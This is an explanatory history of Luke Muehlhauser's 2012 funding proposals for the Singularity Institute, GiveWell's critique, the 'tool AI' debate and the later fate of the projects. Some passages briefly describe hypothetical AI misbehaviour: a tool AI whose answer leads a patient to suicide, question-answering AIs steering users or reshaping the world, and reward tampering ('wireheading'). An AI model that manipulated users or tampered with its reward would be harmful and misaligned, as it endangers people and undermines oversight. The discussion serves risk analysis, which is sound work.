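# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" and the Singularity Institute's case for funding

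## Why did the Singularity Institute have to explain what donations would buy?

"How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" is a series of nine short funding proposals that Luke Muehlhauser wrote in May and June 2012 for readers of the website LessWrong. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with artificial intelligence more capable than people. "AI risk" meant the risk that such a machine would end human civilisation, and Muehlhauser used the proposals to tell donors what the institute could do about it with more money. On 11 May, three weeks before the index to the series appeared, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique in which he advised donors to withhold their money.

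### The institute in early 2012

The institute was founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2013, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. Its central thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Friendly AI" for a smarter-than-human AI built so that its goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky argued that the things people value are a tiny subset of the goals a machine could have, so a powerful machine with carelessly chosen goals would probably destroy us while pursuing them. The institute wanted to work out the theory of Friendly AI before anyone built such a machine, and eventually to assemble a team that could build a friendly one.

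In practice, the institute spent much of its effort finding people who might care about AI risk. It ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. Its main audience was LessWrong, a community of readers drawn by Yudkowsky's "Sequences", more than a million words of essays on how to reason well.

The Singularity Institute ran on little money. Early in 2011, staff told Karnofsky that it spent about $500,000 a year, so a $50,000 gift would have covered about a tenth of that. They said it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky's notes on the conversation list Yudkowsky's salary as around $80,000 and gross receipts for 2009 as $631,794. The institute's tax filings up to 2009 show a surplus in every year except 2008. In July 2012, Yudkowsky mentioned that donations had not yet reached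 $2 million a year.

Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011. He became a research fellow in September and executive director in November, with no previous management experience. He later admitted that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the organisation from the inside.

### GiveWell's question about the next dollar

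GiveWell studies charities and recommends a few of them to donors. It had concentrated on areas such as international aid, but a new branch, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause, and GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. A donor needs to know what the marginal donation, the next sum a charity receives, would add to what would have happened anyway. Another $10,000 may add little, even at a charity that does excellent work, if the charity has no plan for the money or if someone else would have given it.

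In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would lead to more activities. Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, replied on its behalf that it had no immediate plans for more funding. He said it was thinking about better living and working quarters. He added that a future team to build Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork for that team did not exist. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking for a recommendation, and wondered whether its existing donors should treat it as a "hold" or a "sell".

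Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, gave a similar account that May. In the phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, though he thought it could use more to widen the search for answers. So a year before the critique, neither the institute nor one of its most prominent supporters could say in any detail what another donation would accomplish.

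Karnofsky had expressed doubts even earlier, in June 2010, when he wrote on the GiveWell blog that no idea he had heard for directly reducing the risk of human extinction seemed to have a non-negligible effect on survival. He counted an effect as non-negligible only if it exceeded that of everyday good works, which also leave humanity richer and better prepared.

### Would Friendly AI make anyone safer?

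Karnofsky's 2012 critique covered more than the institute's use of money. He also thought its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AI, had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and then switched it on. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. A proof can be valid and still establish the wrong property, as cryptographers have often discovered about their own proofs of security. The programmers' values might be disastrous in a way nobody foresaw, or the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that shows up only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no trial run.

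In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published on 12 June 2012, Yudkowsky agreed that most goals one could prove stable would also kill everyone, so the hard part is to prove the right thing. But he argued that human wishes are only finitely complicated, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that every careful expert would miss something. This weakens the 90% figure more than the worry behind it, because an untested plan with a 30% chance of ending the world would still be terrible if a safer one existed.

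Muehlhauser published his own answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, on 10 July 2012. He saw that the argument depended on whether there was a safer way to build advanced AI. Karnofsky had granted that a theory of Friendliness might reduce the risk somewhat. If there was no safer way, Muehlhauser wrote, then this objection amounted to what the institute had been saying all along.

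### The "tool AI" objection

Karnofsky believed there was a safer way, and gave Google Maps as an example. It considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such software a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows a person the action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries the action out. He argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool, so one should expect the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work. Such a tool could even help people study Friendliness, and so make the institute's earlier theory obsolete. It bothered him that the institute had published practically nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent.

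Karnofsky and Tallinn had already spent weeks discussing tool AI in 2011. Karnofsky had sketched, in a few lines of code, a program that would predict the outcome of each possible action, score it, and report the action with the highest score. He thought only the prediction function was beyond existing human and computer abilities, and he pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. Tallinn objected that this function hid all the problems. He also said that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that asks it for the best action and then performs the answer. Competing teams would have strong reasons to do so. Tallinn reckoned that the institute's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was a tool, had no side effects, and was never used to build another kind of AGI. He put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below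 1%. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

Yudkowsky replied that the sketch was less simple than it looked. No planner can run through all possible actions, so a real one must take shortcuts, and its answer will depend on which plans those shortcuts make easy to find. Reporting the answer is hard too. If the machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check the claim by reading the sequence. If the designers then tell the machine to choose explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, it has to select its words by their effect on a person, and that can go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease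 at no cost.

Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent. He also argued that the idea of building a tool was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for passing over it. Pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it, and plenty of software already acts without human approval, such as fuel control in cars and high-frequency trading.

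Karnofsky replied with a concrete procedure based on AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. People would have an approximation of AIXI print its plan instead of acting, question it about the consequences, and adjust the program until the plan looked safe. Only then would they carry out the plan, so they would be relying on experiment instead of theory. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's equations score only the machine's own sensory input. Nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world or how to tell what its internal models referred to.

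That rules out AIXI as an example, but it doesn't refute the broader case for learning by experiment. Tallinn and Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether a tool stays a tool. Gwern later added, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that even a machine built only to answer questions could do better by changing the world to make it more predictable, or by steering its users towards easy questions. Karnofsky was right in his narrower complaint that the institute had never set out its case. After reading a draft of the critique, Muehlhauser had said that its objections were either right, especially about past competence, or wrong but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

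### How much has to go as predicted?

Karnofsky also thought the institute's story needed too many things to happen in the right order. In his view, the theory of Friendliness would matter if general AI arrived in a sudden jump, but if specialised programs improved step by step, they would transform the world first, including the study of AI safety. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or meaningless. On a call with Tallinn, he had compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the computer existed. Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the concepts were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. Tallinn answered that he felt like a man with a terminal disease, for whom starting too early was much better than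 doing nothing.

Muehlhauser's reply dropped the claim that AI would improve in a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people want. Research could improve the odds that they do, he said, but hardly anyone was doing it. He added that a Friendly AI team would not bet on one theory about machines thirty years away, because part of its job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant.

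This makes the case for worrying about AI much more robust. It also makes the institute harder to evaluate, as Karnofsky noticed in his response. An organisation with one narrow technical aim can set expectations, and donors can see whether it meets them. If it instead promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means prove useful, it is asking donors to trust its team, so the team has to be more impressive.

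### The record

The team did not impress Karnofsky. The institute had few strong endorsements. Thiel supported it, but Karnofsky knew of no public statement in which Thiel agreed with its specific views. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. They spent their time on blog posts and rationality training, although the stated goal was a theory of Friendly AI. The institute avoided tests it might fail, such as developing a harmless commercial product, and its published goals were vague, such as "publish more papers".

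In 2009 (2010 by Muehlhauser's account), someone stole $118,803 from the institute, equal to 22% of its 2009 budget of $541,080. Karnofsky took the theft as a major failure of hiring or internal controls. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had won court judgments for much of the money and that three or four people now checked its accounts. Yudkowsky said the board had expected donors to punish the institute for disclosing the theft and had disclosed it anyway. The institute still had no independent audit in July 2012. Muehlhauser said it could not afford one and offered to set aside any donations earmarked for that purpose.

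Muehlhauser conceded most of the other criticisms, including that the institute had not tried hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. But he defended the blog posts and conferences. He argued that a Friendly AI team needed a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute first had to build a community that could supply both. He also said that since September 2011 the institute had gained a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and records of what its larger projects cost.

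Yudkowsky remarked that none of this could have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things." Many of the improvements had cost very little, and several came from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. This was an awkward answer for a fundraiser, since a donor could fairly ask why money should be the barrier now. Muehlhauser held that the organisation had become able to use the money, and that recruiting and research did cost money.

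### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of these doubts mattered, because with all of humanity at stake even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a case of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If a large enough promise can outweigh any improbability, anyone can get your money by promising enough. The institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they did not use this argument, though others might use it on their behalf, and Muehlhauser maintained that the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

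Muehlhauser and Karnofsky still disagreed about what the institute should be compared with. Muehlhauser wrote for people who already considered the survival of humanity the most important cause, and he argued that the institute was among the best places for their money. Karnofsky compared it with every organisation that asks for donations. He thought even donors committed to the cause would do better to put their money in a fund reserved for future grants, partly because withholding it would push the institute to improve. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute was probably easier than starting a new one, and that withholding funds would stop reforms already under way.

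### What a list of projects could settle

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response. Muehlhauser designated three pieces totalling 13,940 words. The funding series was not one of them, although Yudkowsky referred readers to it in his reply and Muehlhauser listed it among his attempts to make the institute's case less vague.

A list of projects with prices could answer the question that Murray had been unable to answer in 2011. Donors could also check whether the listed papers appeared, and see whether new money would go to research or to more blogging. Some of the work might eventually supply the clear arguments that Karnofsky had failed to find. But the list could not show that Friendly AI was safer than tool AI, or that theory written in 2012 would matter to machines built in 2040. It also could not show that this team was the right one to fund. To show that, the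 institute would have to finish the projects well enough to impress people who did not already agree with it.

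## What did the 2012 series offer donors, and at what price?

*How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* is a few lines long. Muehlhauser posted it on 1 June 2012 as an index to his series, and described each part as "a concrete proposal, with cost estimates". He had posted the first proposal on 25 May and added the last two on 6 June. In July, while arguing about Karnofsky's critique, he called the series a list of things the institute was already doing, or could start almost immediately if it had the money.

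Some of the proposals are for pieces of writing, others are for finding and persuading people, and the last is partly a plan to fix the institute itself. The table gives Muehlhauser's figures, added up where he listed the parts separately.

| Proposal | What it would produce | Cost | Under way in June 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly wiki | About 110 articles on AI risk | $462,000 over two years | No, still weighing costs and benefits |
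| Commissioned papers | Journal articles by outside academics | $20,000 for the first grant | Yes |
| Primers | Ten-page introductions | $5,000 and 80 hours of the author's time each | One similar booklet nearly finished |
| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | A technical research agenda | $40,000, two months of Yudkowsky's time and 150 hours of Muehlhauser's | No |
| Research community | A survey article, a conference, perhaps a journal | $5,500 and 30 hours for the survey, no figure for the rest | Survey only |
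| Young mathematicians | A summer camp, book mailings, sponsored events | About $30,000 for the camp, no figure for the rest | Camp due in August |
| Outreach to AI researchers | More concern for safety in the field | No figure | A historical study |
| Strategic research | Analysis of how AI may develop and which actions would help | Researchers' time | Yes, part-time |
| Friendly AI team | A better-run institute and suitable recruits | No figure | Six of ten management reforms |

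### The wiki

Muehlhauser's first and most expensive proposal, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, was for an online encyclopaedia of AI risk written at about the level of *Scientific American*. The institute would choose the authors, and its own researchers would edit the articles at first. His sample titles include "AI Boxing" (keeping a dangerous machine confined) and "Wireheading" (tampering with one's own reward signal).

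Muehlhauser expected most of the articles to contain research that nobody had published, even in a blog comment. It was in the heads and private documents of a few people, such as Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Anyone who wanted a clear picture had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, work out the missing steps, and then talk to the experts for dozens of hours. By Muehlhauser's account, a gifted mathematician who tried this would say which parts of Yudkowsky's essays didn't make sense, and the staff would agree, because nobody had written up four of the roughly 55 pieces of the picture.

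A wiki also suits an argument with many premises. Someone who already expects powerful AI soon can skip the articles on timing and go straight to those on why confinement might fail. Muehlhauser thought no single journal article could do this, since each reader has different objections.

Muehlhauser gave ballpark figures for two years' work. He estimated $48,000 for staff time, $30,000 for design, development and hosting, and $384,000, or $16,000 a month, for remote researchers, the part-time contractors who did literature searches and drafting. The total of $462,000, about $4,200 an article, was nearly as much as the whole institute had been spending in a year.

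Muehlhauser's estimate of staff time contains a mistake. He allowed 1,920 hours and explained them as "80 hrs/week for 24 months", but a reader pointed out that 80 × 24 is 1,920 only if the 80 hours are monthly. At 80 hours a week, two years would come to 8,320 hours. At the $25 an hour that his figures imply, staff time would then cost $208,000 and the whole wiki $622,000. He probably meant monthly hours, since his budget would otherwise pay staff less than $6 an hour. That leaves about 17 hours of staff time per article, which seems little time for part-time contractors to write up research that other people mostly haven't written down.

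Many readers liked the idea, but Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, wanted the staff to write up their unpublished ideas as posts or papers and improve LessWrong's existing wiki. He had noticed that Muehlhauser's own essay series tended to lay out the basics in preparation for "getting to the good stuff" and then stop before reaching it. He didn't want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that all of Dai's suggestions were in the works. The institute did expand the LessWrong wiki that year, according to *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*.

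The person who ran a private wiki at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, said it hadn't been a great success and thought a dozen well-kept pages would be enough. Muehlhauser answered that the Oxford wiki was underfunded, and that he would build his own only if he could pay people to write it. Paying writers would address the risk of the wiki being abandoned, but only while the funding lasted.

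### Papers, primers and a research agenda

*Funding Good Research* offered donors a smaller project, in which the institute would pay academics to write papers that it wanted but couldn't write itself. The institute had already given the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write an introduction to timeless decision theory (TDT). In TDT, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, an agent chooses as if its decision also settled what every close copy of it will decide.

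The institute first decided which paper it wanted, then approached a few productive academics who might write it well. If one accepted, the grant came with a list of acceptable journals. Briggs's list had ten, including *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Review*. The institute commented on outlines and drafts, and the author submitted the paper and revised it for publication. Briggs was a strong choice because *The Philosopher's Annual* had already picked two Briggs papers on decision theory, each as one of the ten best papers of its year.

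One reader granted that $20,000 is a lot for just a journal article, but expected a single Briggs paper to get more attention from philosophers than dozens by others. The work would also take many months, because Briggs had to condense about 200 pages of material into 20 or 30. At $20,000, that is between $670 and $1,000 a page. Another reader, who had just written a paper for the US Department of Defense, put its cost at $2,000 a page.

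Muehlhauser gave three more examples of papers to commission, without claiming that any was a good investment. In one, someone like the computer scientist Steve Omohundro would strengthen Omohundro's 2007 argument that advanced AIs will come to behave like the rational agents of economics. Such behavior would make their goals easier to predict. Another would examine how a machine could learn people's preferences from their inconsistent choices, using neuroscience to tell which choices to discount.

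The primers were for people who would never read the Sequences. Each would introduce a topic such as Friendly AI or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in about ten pages. Muehlhauser budgeted 80 hours for the main author, $4,000 for remote research and $1,000 for design. These estimates are better supported than most in the series, because he had already spent about 60 hours writing *Facing the Singularity*, a booklet of similar length that Tallinn was sending to newcomers. His $2,000 for each translation looks high. One reader quoted a rate of about 8 euros per thousand words for Romanian, at which a 14,000-word booklet would cost just over 100 euros, though Muehlhauser's price included checks by several translators.

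Muehlhauser could name only three people who might write a primer well: Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander (who posted as Yvain) and himself. All three were busy, so money wasn't really the obstacle. He also suggested leaving printed copies in top mathematics departments. A reader advised him to think twice before letting the institute become known for that.

The same shortage affected *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*. Muehlhauser first suggested this document in April 2011, when he was an intern. People who became convinced that Friendly AI was important kept asking what the technical research agenda was, and the institute had explained very little of it. Under the plan, Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems in blog posts. Muehlhauser would then organise about ten researchers to turn the posts into an academic document, with Yudkowsky's help when they needed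 it.

One sample problem was to find a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones. The standard version treats the predictor as outside the world it observes, but a real AI is part of the world and can be damaged or altered by it. Another was to use microeconomics to model how fast a self-improving machine would become more capable.

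Muehlhauser wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, and compared it to the DNA of a synthetic supervirus. The secrecy made at least one reader uncomfortable, and it is awkward for donors too, because outsiders can't check whether a secret agenda exists. The $40,000 also did not include Yudkowsky's two months. He hadn't yet gone back to AI research because he was helping to launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training nonprofit that the institute was spinning off.

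### Finding the people

Muehlhauser began his proposal for building a research community by counting about four AI risk researchers at the institute and four at Oxford, and several of them had other duties. At the institute, the researcher Carl Shulman spent 40% of his time on the work, Muehlhauser spent 25% and the remote researcher Kaj Sotala spent 90%, which adds up to about one and a half full-time jobs. A separate proposal for strategic research had to rely on the same few people.

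Sotala was working on a survey called "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", which would explain the problem and sort the proposed solutions, from legal controls to confining the machine. Muehlhauser put its final cost at $5,000 for Sotala and $500 for other help, plus 30 hours of his own time. He also hoped to develop some sessions at that year's AGI meeting into a conference, but had no estimate for it. A reader objected that a separate conference or journal might cut AI risk researchers off from neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser listed the wiki and "Open Problems" again under this heading, so a donor adding up the series would have to avoid counting them twice.

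Friendly AI would need new mathematics, and Muehlhauser wanted to reach the people who could invent it while they were young. He thought they would then be more open to radical ideas, less tied to their careers and better at mathematics. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* gives only one price, roughly $30,000 for SPARC, a week-long summer camp on rationality for exceptional high-school mathematicians. The camp would have no classes on existential risk, but he expected it to draw students towards effective charity in general. He also wanted to give mathematics departments the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, and to sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. He hadn't finished costing either proposal.

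The evidence about age was mixed. One reader quoted a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, which found that mathematicians produce the most work in their late twenties or early thirties, though its average quality doesn't change with age. The same reader then recalled once citing studies that favoured the middle-aged.

Another reader asked why SPARC should do better than the established mathematics camps that recruited the same students. The reply was that those camps taught different things and didn't put students in touch with the institute. The reader was also asked what measure of effectiveness they had in mind. That was a fair question, but one would expect the people spending $30,000 to have chosen a measure themselves.

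*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* lists no prices. The institute was studying scientists who had given up dangerous work or turned to activism because of it. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project before the end of the war, and Paul Berg joined a voluntary pause in research on recombinant DNA. Muehlhauser hoped to learn what had motivated them and to use it with AI researchers such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. One reader recommended starting with the few researchers who already sympathised, since they could explain how to persuade the rest. Another thought this was the proposal most likely to do harm, because if the institute's staff came across as cranks, they would make concern about safety look cranky too.

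Muehlhauser didn't assume that the institute should host a team to build Friendly AI. He argued in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* that preparing for one would be worthwhile anyway, because it would improve the organisation and bring capable people to the cause. He listed ten reforms and marked six as under way:

- hiring a bookkeeper and improving the accounts
- rebuilding the website
- preparing better material for major donors
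- writing standard policies, to make a tax audit less disruptive
- making the Singularity Summit more profitable and more relevant to AI risk
- spinning off CFAR

The institute still planned to create a board of trustees for fundraising, set up an endowment for core researchers, and seek and follow advice from experienced heads of research groups. Muehlhauser stressed that all this cost money, but he didn't say how much.

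The team's members would have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and committed to reducing AI risk. They would also need mathematical ability "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". Muehlhauser admitted that the number of such people on Earth might be very close to zero. The institute would therefore look first for people with the mathematical ability, then teach them about AI risk and rationality, and give the best of them a three-month trial.

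Several readers criticized the olympiad standard, arguing that contest problems are artificial, many winners have had years of coaching, and research takes a different kind of training. Muehlhauser replied that he meant a level of ability, which people could show in other ways. Someone who had helped select students for SPARC defended contests as an early sign of general intelligence, with fewer false positives than almost anything else available before a research career begins. That's a good reason to use contests to select students for a summer camp, but a weaker reason to use them to hire researchers, who may have research to show.

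### What would a dollar achieve?

Sotala had raised the main difficulty in response to the wiki. He wrote that almost any spending can sound attractive with some effort, but a budget should go to whatever is most useful. Muehlhauser agreed, quoted the objection at the start of his next post and went on listing alternatives. After he finished the list, John Maxwell's *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* asked readers for more, and told them not to look at Muehlhauser's ideas first in case they narrowed their thinking.

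The series gave donors more options but no way to choose among them. Muehlhauser priced hours, contractors and printing, but he didn't estimate how much a wiki or a summer camp would reduce the risk. He also didn't compare his prices with those of the Future of Humanity Institute, which took donations too. Shulman had said in 2011 that about $200,000 would pay for a researcher there for two years, including overheads. The wiki budget would have paid for two such researchers for two years, with $62,000 left over, although Shulman warned that a typical new hire would be less productive than Bostrom.

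Someone had tried to calculate the risk reduced per dollar a year earlier. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011) came out of an evening's brainstorming at a rationality camp. Its model assumes that a single AI researcher, picked at random, has the key insight behind AGI, and that humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. Good papers about safety would persuade more researchers to do so. The reduction in risk per dollar is then:

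A × R / (100 × C)

Here A is the probability of an AI that would be disastrous without precautions, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would win over, and C is the cost of one paper. For illustration, the post used 10% for A, 30% for R and $100,000 for C. A hundred papers would then cost $10 million and lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3, or three percentage points, which is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. With 7 billion people alive, each dollar saves 21 lives. (The post's own answer, "a little over two", is an arithmetical slip.)

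The post's author found the result suspiciously good but couldn't see what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a researcher who cares about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build a safe AI, which may need a completely different design. He added that if the researcher gives up instead, the next one carries on, so persuasion only causes a delay. Shulman said that assuming a randomly chosen researcher makes the odds look too good, because careless teams can move faster and are more likely to finish first. An institute staff member clarified that the model wasn't the institute's.

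Dividing by 100 is also a problem. It gives the average effect of a hundred papers, but a donor wants to know the effect of the next one. One reader wondered what an eleventh paper on the dangers of AGI could add to the first ten.

But the estimate depends mostly on its inputs. The illustrative numbers imply a cost of about five cents per life. One reader's corrections for Yudkowsky's kind of objection cut the benefit by a factor of about 300, which raises the cost to $14 per life. Another reader asked why A shouldn't be 0.000001%, which raises the cost to about $480,000 and makes wells in Africa the better buy. Nobody had the evidence to narrow this range, so Muehlhauser understandably didn't attempt a cost-per-life estimate in 2012. He could still have predicted something smaller, such as how many SPARC students would go on to work on AI safety, and checked it later.

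### Could the institute deliver?

The institute had already let donors choose which papers to fund in a 2010 fundraising challenge. When a reader asked about the papers a year later, Shulman said that versions of many had appeared, but with great delays. He blamed the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. An outside author had agreed to write one of the papers but never delivered it. Most donors hadn't wanted to choose. They earmarked money for only two papers, and the rest of the donations went mainly to general funds. If donors behaved the same way in 2012, the series would have mattered to them more as evidence that the institute had plans than as a price list.

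One commenter on the index doubted that the institute's managers could handle more than about twice their current budget. Doubling it would have paid for the wiki, at $231,000 a year, and most of the cheaper projects. Muehlhauser's own time was more limited, since he also had an organisation to run. Writing all five of the primers he suggested would have taken him 400 hours, on top of 150 for "Open Problems" and 30 for Sotala's survey, for a total of more than fourteen full working weeks.

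## Which of the publications and outreach projects were carried out?

Between 2012 and 2014 the institute carried out several of the cheaper projects, including the survey article, the summer camp and the Harry Potter giveaway. It apparently never built the scholarly wiki, the most expensive item on the list. Some of the other plans lapsed because the institute changed its mind about what was worth funding. MIRI (2013) announced in a strategy post that April, ten months after the series ended, that it would cut back public outreach and prioritize mathematical research.

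### The wiki

The institute began with the smaller job that Wei Dai had suggested. In November 2012 Sotala reported in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* that eleven people had written or greatly expanded a set of articles on LessWrong's existing wiki. He called this preparation for the "more ambitious" scholarly wiki, so that plan had not been dropped. He had put content ahead of presentation and hoped readers would tidy up the grammar and style.

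One reader listed twelve further articles they would like to see. Another, who posted as AlexMennen, wrote seven of them, and a third person wrote an eighth. Muehlhauser had said in the comments on *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* that he had "no hope of doing this entirely with volunteers", and the response suggests that he was a little too pessimistic. But the volunteers were explaining ideas already in circulation, such as the doomsday argument, whereas the scholarly wiki was supposed to contain unpublished research, which outsiders could hardly write up.

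There seems to be no record of MIRI building the scholarly wiki or announcing that it had abandoned it. But the April 2013 strategy removed most of the reason for the wiki. MIRI doubted that more explanatory writing "of the kind we can easily purchase" would be worth much. Several papers already existed, Sotala's survey was forthcoming, and Bostrom was writing a scholarly book, *Superintelligence*.

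Muehlhauser partly reversed this judgment less than a year later. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), he wrote that MIRI and its Oxford colleagues had an unusually large backlog of finished research that nobody had explained clearly, and that an hour spent explaining it tended to be worth more than an hour of new research. He had originally argued for the wiki on the same grounds. By then he was relying largely on Bostrom's book. MIRI had already spent more than 100 hours commenting on the drafts, and it planned to promote the book and write a reading guide. A book by one well-known Oxford philosopher was probably a better introduction than 110 articles by part-time contractors, although a wiki would have made it easier for readers to go straight to the premise they doubted.

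### Commissioned papers and the survey

The $20,000 paper on timeless decision theory does not seem to have appeared. Briggs's CV (University of Chicago, 2024) doesn't mention the institute's award, but this is weak evidence because academics don't always list every grant. The CV includes an Australian research grant for a project called "Decision Theory in Crisis", which ran from 2013 to 2015, so Briggs was still working on decision theory.

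In April 2013 MIRI published a short paper by Alex Altair, one of its former research fellows, on the theory and recommended it as an introduction for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Altair's version was shorter and more precise than Yudkowsky's original, so it did part of the job that Muehlhauser had given Briggs. But MIRI published it without the approval of a philosophy journal or the name of a philosopher whom other philosophers already read. Readers in 2012 had thought the $20,000 was mostly for those two things.

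Yudkowsky's ideas on decision theory did have trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described refereeing a later paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a philosophy journal. He recommended accepting it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz published his report partly to explain why the theory "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". Muehlhauser's plan to hire someone who knew how to write for that audience therefore looks sensible, but it depended on one person finishing one difficult paper.

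The institute paid for at least one other piece of outside research, Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains". It followed up on Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a paper on how quickly a self-improving machine might become more capable, though MIRI acknowledged that it had to commission this follow-up. MIRI published Grace's report itself, whereas the Briggs grant had come with a list of acceptable journals. The works MIRI listed for 2013 include none of the three papers that Muehlhauser had offered as examples in 2012.

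Sotala's survey, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", is the project that most closely matches its proposal. Muehlhauser had budgeted $5,500 and 30 hours of his own time for a journal article. The final cost is not on record. Sotala posted a draft on LessWrong on 16 November 2012. MIRI issued the survey in 2013, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as co-author, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it in 2015. Muehlhauser had said in May 2012 that he was working on the paper with Sotala and Yampolskiy, but he is not one of its authors.

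### Short books

MIRI turned *Facing the Singularity*, the booklet that Muehlhauser had proposed as a model for the primers, into an e-book called *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, people bought 1,379 copies between April and November 2013. A second e-book collected an old debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI would improve, and readers downloaded it at least 1,240 times in its first few months. Muehlhauser guessed that both were worth the small expense, because the text already existed, but had no specific evidence that they had done any good.

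A third book, *Smarter Than Us*, was delayed because MIRI lacked the staff time to edit and publish it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it for MIRI's e-book series in late 2012. MIRI took more than a year to find the time to produce it, and planned to release it in early 2014. In 2012 Muehlhauser had named only three people who might write a primer well, but Armstrong's manuscript suggests that suitable authors were less scarce than that.

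MIRI's 2013 reviews don't mention any of the five ten-page primers Muehlhauser had suggested. They list fourteen short blog posts, on questions such as what intelligence is and whether mathematical proofs can guarantee safety. Each took between 5 and 25 hours, compared with the 80 he had allowed for a primer. One of the longer posts, "When Will AI Be Created?", had about 15,500 page views, more than eleven times the e-book's sales. A page view is a much weaker sign of interest than a purchase, but posts were still a quick way to find out which topics people wanted to read about before anyone wrote a primer.

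Some of the posts also filled gaps that Karnofsky had complained about. The one on mathematical proofs discussed the worry that a proven design could still be unsafe, and Greg Morrisett, a specialist in secure software, told MIRI that he completely agreed with it. GiveWell linked to another post, on combining several imperfect models of a question, when explaining its research methods.

### Building a research community

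Muehlhauser wanted to turn the AGI Impacts sessions of December 2012 into an annual conference, and he considered starting a journal. *Building the AI risk research community* cited the AGI conferences as the precedent because they had created a community around general AI. MIRI's reviews of its outreach and strategic research in 2013 mention neither a follow-up conference nor a journal, so the institute apparently did not carry out either plan.

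A commenter on *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* had warned that a separate conference would have to rely on the institute's academic reputation, and thought it had none. The commenter thought it better to get a session into an established conference and let the subject grow from there. MIRI came to a similar view of its own standing. It reduced outreach in 2013 partly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge were doing more of it, with a prestige MIRI said it "cannot match".

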